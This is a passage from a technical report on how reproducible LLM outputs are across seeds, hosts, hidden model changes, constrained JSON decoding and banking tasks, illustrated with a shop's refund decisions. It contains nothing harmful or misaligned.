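This works only if the provider honours the seed and the logits are the same on every run. When one token is clearly ahead, seeded sampling is more sensitive to rounding than greedy decoding. Suppose "approve" is ahead of "refuse" and rounding changes the gap between their logits by 0.01. The probability of approval then moves by about 0.2 percentage points, so about one seed in 500 gives the other decision, while greedy decoding still approves. Such changes have many chances to occur over a long stretch of reasoning.

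Seeded sampling is therefore most useful on servers that the operator controls, or on a service such as EigenAI that promises exact results for a given seed. Even there, the operator has to test seeded sampling under realistic traffic, because other requests' sampling settings can interfere with it, as Xin and colleagues found with SGLang.

Even if a sample is reproducible, someone may have selected it for its result. Someone at the shop who wanted to refuse the customer could try seeds until the model refused, which would take about four attempts on average. An auditor who reran the request with the recorded seed would get the same refusal and find nothing wrong. The shop can prevent this by deriving the seed from the order number by a rule fixed in advance, so the auditor can check the seed as well as the output.

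Customers whose hosted model has no seed or temperature setting can still make its decisions more repeatable by running each request several times and taking the majority decision. If each run independently refuses 27% of the time, a majority of 15 runs refuses only about 2.7% of the time. The reasons will differ in wording, but the decision will usually be the same on a rerun. Using 15 runs costs 15 times as much and helps little in close cases. If each run refuses 45% of the time, the majority still refuses about 35% of the time. Voting also doesn't catch errors that the model makes consistently.

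## The same model served by different providers

The same model can behave differently depending on who runs it, because providers use different software, hardware and settings. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares companies that host its open-weight model, Kimi K2. In November 2025, some hosts of one version correctly formatted every tool call (a structured request to other software, for example to look up an order), while others correctly formatted only about 72%. A developer's own service can also change. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, although the model names stayed the same.

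### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs. It aims for answers of the same quality on all three, but that does not guarantee identical text.

| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, when the fix began to roll out | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
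| Unlikely tokens given high probabilities | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August for Opus, 25 August to 2 September for Sonnet | Not published |
| Most likely tokens lost | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September for Haiku and 12 September for Opus | Not published |

In the first fault, some requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature, prompts of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to those servers. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to a wrong server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some customers got bad answers repeatedly while others saw nothing unusual.

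The second fault came from a misconfiguration of the TPU servers, which occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer or write code with obvious syntax errors.

The third bug affected the step that finds the most likely tokens. Claude is too large for one chip, so the software must compare probabilities across many chips. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the top token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero. Some operations ran in 16-bit precision and others in 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens highest. Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 after correcting the mismatch. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate search for the top tokens, which returned completely wrong results at certain batch sizes. In the refund example, losing the top token, "approve", would reverse the decision, because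 greedy decoding would choose "refuse" instead.

The share of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers varied widely by host, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults affected only Anthropic's own API.

### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. These missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, such as a bad token.

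Benchmark scores are also noisy. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, a benchmark of 500 questions will contain about four affected answers. Even if all four change from right to wrong, the score falls by only 0.8 percentage points, which is less than the 1.8-point standard error of an 80% score on 500 questions. A benchmark also can't detect a routing fault unless its questions pass through the live routing system. Anthropic has since said it will run evaluations continuously in production.

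Users' complaints described different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't at first connect them with that day's traffic change.

If the online shop had sent a refund request to a wrong server on 31 August, its log would still show the right model name and settings. A rerun in October would use the repaired servers and might give a different recommendation, with nothing in the log to explain why.

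### Kimi K2 on competing hosts

Moonshot sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the replies with those from its own API. It measures how often the host's tool calls have the correct format, and how closely the host agrees with Moonshot's API about when to call a tool. The agreement score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{a+b},$$

where *a* is the number of requests on which the host called a tool, *b* the number on which Moonshot's API did, and *c* the number on which both did. The table shows some of the results for the version called K2 0905.

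| Host or software | Requests with tool calls | Correct format | Agreement with Moonshot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | – |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.0% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | At least 80% |

Repeated runs on Moonshot's own API agreed only 84% of the time on average, because the API sampled at a temperature of 0.6. Moonshot therefore accepts any score above 80%. Nebius scored far lower, which implies that it called a tool on only about 485 of the 1,274 requests where Moonshot's API did. A refund agent on such a host would often answer without looking up the order.

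These results are a year old, and the hosts may have fixed the problems since. Moonshot AI released a broader set of tests with a later model, Kimi K2.6, and described it in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. The set includes long maths problems, which reveal compression damage and cache bugs that short tests miss. It takes about 15 hours to run on two eight-GPU servers. Moonshot promised a public leaderboard of hosts, but the announcement gives scores only for Moonshot's own API.

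### Why hosts differ

Outputs differ between hosts partly because many compress the model's weights. Without rescaling, a common 8-bit format stores a weight of 0.13 as 0.125, while the 16-bit format BF16 stores it as 0.1299. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The six 8-bit services scored on average 9 points lower than the 13 BF16 services on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, and 5.5 points lower on another set of maths problems. A general-knowledge test may show no gap. Gao and colleagues present this comparison as a way to detect undisclosed compression, but the hosts had labelled the 8-bit services with terms such as "FP8" or "Turbo". The figures need some caution because the paper gives the largest AIME gap between hosts as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another.

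Another cause of differing output is the chat template, which adds markers that separate the instructions, the user's message and the model's reply. If a host uses an outdated template, as two hosts in the *DiFR* tests did, the model receives a different prompt from the one its developer intended, which can change the output even if the host's arithmetic is exact.

Hosts can also differ in how they handle tool calls. Every earlier tool call in a Kimi K2 conversation should have a label in a fixed form, such as "functions.lookup_order:0". Moonshot's API rewrites other labels before the model reads them, but a host that downloads the weights doesn't get this step with them. Without it, a malformed label can lead the model to write another one, which the software then fails to parse. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that a developer's first attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM was "broken",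 even though Moonshot's API had handled 1,286 tool calls without a format error.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* found that changing only the attention library within one serving program altered the text for 39% to 55% of prompts. It also cites Pape and colleagues, who compared five serving programs using the same weights, prompts, decoding settings, precision and hardware, and found that one model's scores on school maths problems differed by up to 16.6 points. Default settings that users could have corrected caused part of the gap, and numerical differences caused the rest. *Attention to Detail* (2026) found that vLLM's attention library and caching settings could shift accuracy about as much as switching to a model of a different size, although random sampling may explain some of that shift.

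Finally, a gateway may send the same request to a different host each time. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied AI Ping, a routing service that several of them work for. Choosing among hosts cut the cost of Qwen3-32B by 37.8%, but the study didn't test whether the hosts' answers were equally good. Hosts differed in how much text they accepted, and when a request failed, some reported success but returned an empty reply. The shop's software could log that as an empty recommendation. A customer who needs reproducible output should therefore use the same host every time, as well as the same model. OpenRouter has a setting for this, which Moonshot recommends for testing hosts.

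### Testing which model an API serves

Customers can test a host without access to its servers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sample outputs from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, and test whether both sets could come from the same source. They measure the similarity *s* of two outputs by counting the positions at which they have the same character. If *p* and *p′* are outputs of the trusted copy and *q* and *q′* are outputs of the API, the distance between the two sources is

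$$D = \mathbb{E}[s(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[s(q,q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[s(p,q)].$$

Suppose two outputs from the same source match at 30 positions on average, but two outputs from different sources match at only 25. Then *D* is 30 + 30 − (2 × 25) = 10. If the sources were the same, *D* would be close to zero. To check whether chance could explain a *D* of 10, the tester repeatedly shuffles the outputs between the two groups and counts how often *D* is at least 10.

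The test detected compression and watermarking with a median success rate of 77%, using ten outputs for each of 25 prompts. In the summer of 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the nine companies disclosed optimisations that change a model's output.

The test uses outputs sampled at temperature 1, so it also works for hosted models that no longer accept a temperature of zero. Customers of a closed model have no trusted copy to test against, but they can save a few hundred outputs on the first day and compare later ones with them.

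A dishonest host could try to avoid detection by using a cheaper model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that is better at detecting this. The test ranks one API output per prompt against about 100 outputs from a trusted copy of the model. If the models are the same, the API's output is equally likely to land at any rank. Log-probabilities, where a host provides them, are stronger evidence than text, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025).

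The risk of being served a different model from the one advertised is greatest with unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 services from three resellers with a tool that identifies models by their answers to selected questions. Eleven matched a different model from the one advertised, including two sold as GPT-5 that most resembled a GLM model with only 9 billion parameters. The tool raised false alarms 3% of the time on known models, so about one would be expected among 24 services.

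A service can also pass the identity test but perform badly. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model but, for unknown reasons, answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official API.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

A provider that passes a test today may change the model next month. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model services for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the log-probabilities for the first token of the reply. They detected 37 likely changes, or 0.86 per service per year. If changes came at random at that rate, a service would have a 42% chance of going a year without one.

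Thirty-four of the changes were in open-weight models, and none were in OpenAI's 19 services. When the team asked four companies about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

Only 23% of the services the team could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the output text. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied at temperature zero, so that the output varies between them because of numerical noise. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time.

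Suppose a customer has five such prompts, each returning its two tokens equally often, and samples each prompt three times. If nothing has changed, all three samples of a given prompt will agree 25% of the time. All five prompts would do this only about 0.1% of the time, so seeing it would be strong evidence of a change.

The team found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services within 23 days. The host Together AI had announced one of them in its public changelog. On 29 January 2026 it redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has twice as many parameters. A customer who had chosen a numbered version would still have received another model's output.

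### What to ask a provider

These cases suggest six questions for anyone who may need to regenerate an output later:

1. Does this name always refer to the same weights? A pinned snapshot, meaning a fixed version with its own name, is safer than an alias that moves to each new version. But customers should ask whether the pin also covers the chat template, software and hardware, since Anthropic's faults changed Claude's output under fixed version names.
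2. When will you retire this version, and what will happen to requests after that? An error is better than a redirect, because the customer notices it. If the shop's customers can dispute a refund for two years, the version has to remain available for at least that long.
3. At what precision do you store the weights and the cache, and which template, tool-call parser and serving software do you use? The answer should cover the specific service, since one host may sell both 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model.
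4. Do other customers share the machines, and can my requests go to another type of hardware or another host?
5. How much notice will you give of changes, including changes to software and hardware? The shop should also ask for the dates of any faults, so it can find the decisions they may have affected.
6. Will you guarantee identical output in writing? The guarantee should state whether it covers bits or only text, on which hardware, and for how long. EigenAI offers such a guarantee, while Anthropic says it never has.

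### Shared, dedicated or self-hosted

With an ordinary hosted API, many customers share the provider's machines. With dedicated hosting, the provider reserves machines for one customer and usually runs the software on them. An organisation that self-hosts runs the model itself, on its own or rented machines.

| | Shared API | Dedicated hosting of an open-weight model | Self-hosting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
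| Model version | Provider may offer pinned snapshots | Contract can fix it | Operator keeps the weights |
| Retirement date | Provider decides | Contract can set it | Operator decides |
| Precision and software | Often undisclosed | Contract can specify them | Operator chooses |
| Capacity | Shared | Reserved | Operator's own |
| Notice of changes | Often none | Contract can require it | Operator makes the changes |
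| Written guarantee of identical output | Rare | Negotiable | None, but the operator can test it |
| Closed frontier models | Available | Not available | Not available |

Dedicated hosting stops other customers' requests from changing the batch size, but a customer's own requests can still change it, so the customer still needs a deterministic serving mode or a record of the batch sizes. Some clouds also sell reserved capacity for closed models, but this may guarantee only speed, so customers should ask whether it also keeps the software and hardware unchanged.

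Self-hosting gives the most control, but the operator has to get the template, parser and settings right. Large models are also expensive to run. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters, so its weights take about 500 gigabytes even at four bits each.

The main drawback of self-hosting is that the available models are less capable. Organisations can't download the weights of Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini, and the best open-weight models are some months behind. This probably wouldn't matter for refund decisions, which a much smaller model could handle with ordinary code to count the days. For harder work, such as finding security flaws in software, a stronger model may matter more than being able to regenerate its output. An organisation that does both could run an open-weight model for decisions an auditor may want to rerun, and use a closed model for the rest and store its outputs.

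## Structured outputs: a summariser whose JSON was always valid

A team at Microsoft built a prototype that summarised the logs of industrial work shifts in JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields. Dashboards, compliance software and the next crew relied on these summaries. According to Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026), every summary was valid JSON, but none met the data contract, the set of sections and fields that the receiving software needed.

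The team had given the model the whole log and a schema (a description of the required fields and their types) and asked for the complete summary in one go. Required sections came back without their subfields or with empty lists. Sections were missing from some summaries, with no pattern that the team could find. A crew member could have opened a summary of a busy shift and found no events or pending tasks listed.

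### Moving the copying into ordinary code

The team then spent a few hours listing every field in a spreadsheet and checking whether its value was already in the log. More than half were, including timestamps, entry numbers, severity levels and the operators' own descriptions. The other fields needed judgement, such as whether a fault was still active or which follow-up tasks a handover note implied.

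The new version works in four steps:

1. Ordinary code copies the existing values from the log and puts the events in order.
2. The model decides which section each log entry belongs in and fills in the fields that need judgement. It labels each answer with the entry's number.
3. Code merges the two. It takes the copied fields only from the log, so the model can't change a severity level. If the model returns a different value for one of these fields, the code keeps the log's value and records the discrepancy.
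4. The model links each conclusion in the summary to the log entries that support it. Microsoft describes this step as the least validated.

On 15 synthetic logs, 47% of the new summaries met the contract at first. Every failure came from a shift where the operator had logged no system conditions, leaving some sections empty. The team changed the code to add an entry stating what was checked and that nothing was found. Fixes of this kind raised compliance to 73% and then to 100%, and it stayed there when the team switched to another model.

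The figure rose from 47% to 100% because code fills empty sections, not because the model's judgement improved. At 100%, no required section is missing, but the model may still have put entries in the wrong section. The team also had no real logs to test on. Still, more than half of the fields no longer depend on a model, so an auditor who reruns a log will get the same values for those fields.

### From a schema to a choice of token

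Even if a prompt asks for JSON, the model can return something else. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking, at each step, every token that would break the format. For example, the online shop's schema might have one field, "decision", whose value must be "approve" or "deny".

1. Before the model starts writing, the software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that produces every permitted text and no others. If the rules also fix the spacing, there are only two permitted texts, `{"decision":"approve"}` and `{"decision":"deny"}`.
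2. As the model writes, the software keeps track of its position in the grammar, called the state. After `{"decision":"`, the output can continue only with `approve"}` or `deny"}`.
3. For that state, the software builds a mask, which marks every token in the vocabulary as permitted or blocked. It permits "approve", "deny" and fragments such as "app" and "den", but blocks "refuse" and "maybe".
4. The software sets the probability of each blocked token to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1. It then takes the top token or draws one at random, as usual.
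5. The chosen token moves the grammar to a new state with a new mask. After "deny", only the closing quotation mark and brace can follow.

As Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write it, the new probability of a token *s* is

$$p_C(s) = \frac{p(s)\,\mathbf{1}[s \in V_C]}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{s' \in V_C} p(s'),$$

where *p*(*s*) is its original probability and *V<sub>C</sub>* is the set of permitted tokens. The bracketed term is 1 for permitted tokens and 0 for blocked ones.

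The mask can change the decision. Suppose a customer asks for a refund 31 days after delivery, one day too late, and the model gives "refuse" a probability of 45%, "approve" 40%, "deny" 10% and everything else 5%. Without the mask, greedy decoding would write "refuse", which is the right decision in a word the shop's software doesn't recognise. The mask leaves only "approve" and "deny", so *Z* is 0.5, their probabilities double to 80% and 20%, and greedy decoding writes "approve".

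The shop can make this much less likely by listing the permitted values in the prompt, so that the model puts its probability on "deny" instead of "refuse". *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) excluded masks without format instructions from its tests because the output was incoherent.

Another weakness is that the mask is applied one token at a time. Suppose the schema permits "approve" and "deny" but not "defer", and the model splits "defer" into "de" and "fer", and "deny" into "de" and "ny". In a doubtful case it gives "de" 55% and "approve" 40%, and after "de" it gives "fer" 96% and "ny" 4%. Greedy decoding takes "de", and the mask then permits only "ny". The output is "deny", although the model gave that word a probability of only 2.2%. Among the permitted values, "approve" had 95% of the probability. Lee and colleagues describe methods that try to compare complete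 outputs in this way, but an exact comparison takes too much computation.

Constrained decoding makes repeated outputs more alike. The schema often permits only one token at field names and brackets, so rounding can't change the output at those points. In the shop's schema, the only open choice is between "approve" and "deny", so rounding can change the output only there. But the mask doesn't alter the gap between the logits of "approve" and "deny", so if the two were nearly tied before masking, they still are.

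A mask could have forced Microsoft's prototype to include every required section. But if the schema had also banned empty lists, the mask would have blocked the closing bracket until the list had an entry, and the model would have had to invent an event for a quiet shift. Allowing a "no events" entry avoids this.

### Valid, conforming, correct and repeatable

Structured output needs separate checks for valid syntax, conformity to the schema, correct values and identical values on a rerun. Suppose the shop's schema requires a decision and a whole number of days since delivery. For the original refund request, the correct values are an approval and 28 days.

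| Output | Valid JSON | Conforms to the schema | Correct values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `{"decision":"approve","days":28` | No | No | – |
| `{"decision":"approve","days":"28"}` | Yes | No, because "28" is text | – |
| `{"decision":"deny","days":34}` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `{"decision":"approve","days":28}` | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Repeatability isn't in the table because a single output can't show it.

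Providers' guarantees cover only the first two columns. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* gives the example of a booking system that needs the number of passengers. Without strict mode, Claude might return it as text, such as "two" or "2". Strict mode guarantees a whole number, but that number may not match how many people are travelling.

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) found that many outputs that conformed to a schema were still wrong. Ray had a 1.5-billion-parameter model turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry conformed to the schema, whether the prompt only described the format or constrained decoding enforced it. But 91.5% of the entries were correct with the prompt alone, and only 48% with constrained decoding. In one case, a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute one, which calendar software would have accepted.

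It isn't clear why accuracy fell so far. If a model's free output already conforms, a mask that blocks only invalid tokens should leave it almost unchanged. In 102 of the 104 failures, only the duration was wrong. The decoder may have imposed something else, such as a different field order or spacing, that this small model handled badly.

Ray also tested three small models on simpler tasks. Constrained decoding raised conformity from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of outputs that were both usable by software and correct changed little, from 12% to 11%. The share that conformed but were wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. Many wrong answers had previously arrived in broken JSON, which software can reject. With constrained decoding they looked like good data, so an operator who tracked only parsing errors would have seen an improvement.

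One user reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, returned different but valid JSON when a request was repeated. The user sent the same picture of a motorcycle twice, with a seed of 42 and a temperature of 0.1, and asked for a JSON list of any racing numbers that were perfectly sharp. The first reply was `[]`, which the user considered correct, and the second was `["11"]`. Both fit the schema, which allows either a closing bracket or a quotation mark after the opening bracket, so whether the list contained a number depended on a single token. The model could reason before answering, so the two runs may have diverged before the list began.

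### Comparing the data instead of the text

Two JSON outputs can contain the same data in different text. Most software treats `{"decision":"approve","days":28}` and `{ "days": 28.0, "decision": "approve" }` as equivalent, but a character-by-character comparison would report a difference, and their hashes would not match. *Structure-BiEval* (2026) similarly found that standard text-similarity scores heavily penalise a harmless change in the order of fields.

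The shop can solve this by converting both outputs to a *canonical form*, a single agreed way of writing the same data, before comparing them. Its software could parse each output, sort the fields alphabetically, remove the spacing between them and write every number in the same style. If the resulting texts are identical, the outputs contain the same data. The shop can also log a hash of the canonical text so that an auditor can quickly check a rerun against it.

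The shop has to decide which differences count. *STED and Consistency Scoring* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) treats the text "123" and the number 123 as equivalent, whereas Anthropic's booking example treats the same kind of difference as an error. The right choice depends on the receiving software, and a strict schema avoids the question by allowing only one type. Long order numbers should be text regardless, because many programs store JSON numbers in floating-point form, which would turn 9007199254740993 into 9007199254740992 and make two different orders look identical.

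Lists also need a rule for whether order matters. The order of a refund's two reason codes probably doesn't matter, but the order of the steps for handling a return does. Wang and colleagues' method ignores order in all lists, while *Object Aligner* (2026), a tool for scoring JSON, lets the schema specify whether order matters for each list. SQL needs its own rules because differently written queries can return the same rows.

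Canonical form doesn't help with free text inside a field. If the shop's schema includes a written reason, two runs can return the same decision but word the reason differently and fail the comparison, so a fixed set of reason codes is easier to check. The shop should also keep the original JSON text, because if a rerun returns the same data with its fields in a different order, something in the model or software may have changed.

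### Whether a required format makes answers worse

Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether strict output formats make a model's answers worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that they could hinder reasoning but improve classification, where they rule out stray answers. The software company dottxt published a reply the same year, using the same datasets, and found that structured generation improved results. According to *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), dottxt attributed the earlier finding to differences between the prompts used in the structured and unstructured tests.

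Yuan, Zhao and their team at American Express then asked GPT-4o to answer eight kinds of reasoning question in JSON, XML and YAML. They judged each of the 24 combinations of task and format at two levels of statistical significance, and found no causal effect of the format in 43 of the resulting 48 scenarios. At the stricter level, only two combinations showed an effect. JSON lowered the score for tracking shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML raised the score for joining the last letters of words from 94.0% to 97.7%.

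Lee and colleagues measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. On six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it through constrained decoding lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy on average when prompted for a format. Enforcing an unusual format could still lower accuracy sharply. GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on maths problems fell by 59.4 points with enforced XML, but rose by 2.2 with enforced JSON.

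*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports a very different result for Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows each model's accuracy on hard competition maths problems when it reasoned freely and when it had to put its reasoning and answer into JSON.

| Model | Free reasoning | JSON |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 44.0% |
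| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 34.3% |

The length of Fan's format probably explains much of the disagreement about Haiku. The format had separate fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, the checked steps and the answer, and many of Haiku's replies hit the token limit before they were complete. Cut-off replies can't be the whole explanation for every model, because GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points when Fan raised the limit fourfold and no replies were cut off.

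Stronger models can lose accuracy too if the problems are hard enough. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on AIME competition problems. That is a net loss of 7 answers out of 133, so some of it may be chance.

Forcing GPT-4o-mini to reply with a tool call caused the largest drop in accuracy in Fan's tests, from 60% to 10%. The model usually filled in the answer without writing any reasoning first.

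Nguyen and colleagues argue that the mask itself doesn't cause the error. If the schema permits the right answer and the reasoning before it stays the same, masking divides the answer's probability by *Z* at each step. *Z* is never more than 1, so the probability can't fall. For the customer who was a day late, the probability of "deny" rose from 10% to 20%.

This proof has two limits. It counts "refuse" as a wrong answer because software can't extract it in the required form. It also applies only to random sampling, and greedy decoding would have approved that late refund.

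The team's experiments support the argument for sensible schemas. With the same prompt and expected format, constrained decoding matched or beat free output on ten open-weight models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from ruling out impossible answers. In a puzzle about the last letters of four names, for example, the schema allowed only four-letter answers.

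Other studies found that constraining output hurt performance in particular settings. Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, but often hurt instruction-tuned models on generation tasks. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), accuracy fell from 50% to 38% when a model had to reflect on its own answers in a fixed structure, though the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

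The most reliable remedy is to let the model reason freely before it writes the JSON. Fan found that this recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the lost accuracy, either with a second request that only reformats the answer or with a model that thinks before it replies. The newest Claude models decide when to think, so the shop can't assume that one has reasoned before it writes the JSON.

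But free reasoning makes reruns less alike, because two runs can diverge before they reach the decision. Putting the decision first avoids this, but the model then has to decide without working through the dates. The shop can avoid this trade-off by having code count the days or make the decision.

### Temperature changes values more than structure

Wang and colleagues measured how output varied with temperature on six models, including several versions of Claude. They ran 75 JSON tasks ten times each at nine temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept almost exactly the same structure throughout, with a structural score of 1.000 at temperature 0.1 and 0.988 at 0.9, but its content score fell from 0.565 to 0.414. Llama 3.3 70B's structural score stayed at about 0.83 while its content score fell from 0.387 to 0.215.

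A score of 0.565 doesn't mean that 56.5% of the content matched. The formula starts from σ̂, the standard deviation of the similarities between outputs, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{1}{1+2\hat{\sigma}}\right)^{20}$$

The power of 20 magnifies small differences, so a σ̂ of only 0.014 gives a score of about 0.565. The formula also measures how much the similarities vary, not how high they are, so ten outputs that were all equally unlike one another would get a perfect score. The results suggest that structure is steadier than content, but they don't show how often a rerun would return the same values.

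*AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) compared answers across three runs, at temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Agreement fell as the temperature rose, most clearly for Claude models and Mistral Large, and outputs deviated from the requested format more often. Constrained decoding would prevent the format errors at any temperature, including on hosted models that no longer accept temperature zero, but it wouldn't make the answers agree.

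Values can also repeat because a model has a strong default. Evstafev (2025), in *The Paradox of Stochasticity*, had three small models invent people in JSON at temperatures from 0 to 1. Of the 889 records, 68% had the first name John or Jane, and these names dominated at every temperature. A team that tested repeatability on such fields would learn little about whether a model gives the same answer on a borderline refund. Evstafev's software also retried failed outputs up to ten times, so the finished records understate how often the models broke the format.

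### Limits on current services

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all offer structured output through their APIs. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced support for JSON schemas on all actively supported Gemini models and better control over field order. The order matters if the shop cares whether the model writes its reason before or after its decision.

A provider may support only part of the schema language. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* lists number ranges and text lengths among the unsupported features. The shop can require a refund to be a number, but it needs its own code to reject one that is negative or larger than the purchase price. The range and length limits that helped in Nguyen and colleagues' tests are therefore easier to enforce on a self-hosted model.

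A request for structured output can still return no JSON, even though Anthropic describes these outputs as "always valid". Thinking counts towards the token limit on Claude Fable 5.2, so a request with a low limit can end before the model starts its answer. A safety classifier can also block the request. The shop's software should check why the model stopped before it tries to read a decision.

Developers used to get JSON by forcing a tool call or by starting the model's reply with an opening brace, but Anthropic says both return an error on Fable 5.2. The model also doesn't support structured outputs for organisations that manage their own encryption keys, though Claude Opus 5.5 does. Banks and security teams are among the most likely to manage their own keys. Those that do have to ask for JSON in the prompt when they use Fable 5.2, and validate every reply in their own code.

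## 480 runs on financial tasks: SQL, summaries and document questions

In *LLM Output Drift* (2025), IBM researchers Khatchadourian and Franco tested how often five language models returned identical text on three banking tasks. They ran each model 16 times per task at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2. At 0.2, four of the models still wrote identical SQL every time, but their answers to document questions matched in 25% to 87.5% of runs. At temperature zero, outputs from the fifth model, GPT-OSS-120B, matched in only 12.5% of runs on all three tasks.

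Khatchadourian and Franco advise banks to use models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work and to prefer SQL and summaries to document questions. The evidence that small models are more repeatable is weak. SQL queries repeated more often than document answers, but that may be partly because they were short.

### Tasks, models and measure

In the SQL task, the models turned requests such as "Compute total amount across all transactions" into queries on a made-up database of about 1,000 entries. In the summary task, they wrote a short client message in JSON that included a compliance disclaimer, which had to match a template exactly.

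The document questions covered the annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. One asked for JPMorgan's net credit losses in 2023, with a citation. The reports run to at least 1.4 million characters each, so software first searched them for relevant passages and put those in the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

Qwen2.5-7B ran on Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. The other four ran on watsonx.ai, IBM's cloud service.

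To compare two outputs *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>, the study divides their edit distance by the length of the longer one:

$$d = \frac{\mathrm{ED}(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

The edit distance ED is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. For example, `SELECT SUM(amount)` and `SELECT sum(amount)` differ in 3 of 18 characters, so *d* is 0.17. The study counts outputs as identical only if *d* is zero, so it would count these as different even though a database treats them the same.

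The table shows the percentage of identical runs at each temperature.

| Model | SQL, 0 | SQL, 0.2 | Summaries, 0 | Summaries, 0.2 | Documents, 0 | Documents, 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 56.3 |
| Granite-3-8B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75.0 | 56.3 |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 56.3 | 25.0 |
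| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5 | 31.3 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

A second measure, factual drift, is the percentage of runs in which a citation or figure changed. For Qwen's document answers at temperature 0.2, factual drift ranged from 0% to 37.5%, while up to 44% of runs differed in their text, so some reruns changed only the wording.

The study didn't measure whether the answers were correct. The paper doesn't report how often GPT-OSS-120B's queries returned the right total, so the model may have written its query differently almost every time and still got the total right.

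### What 16 runs can show

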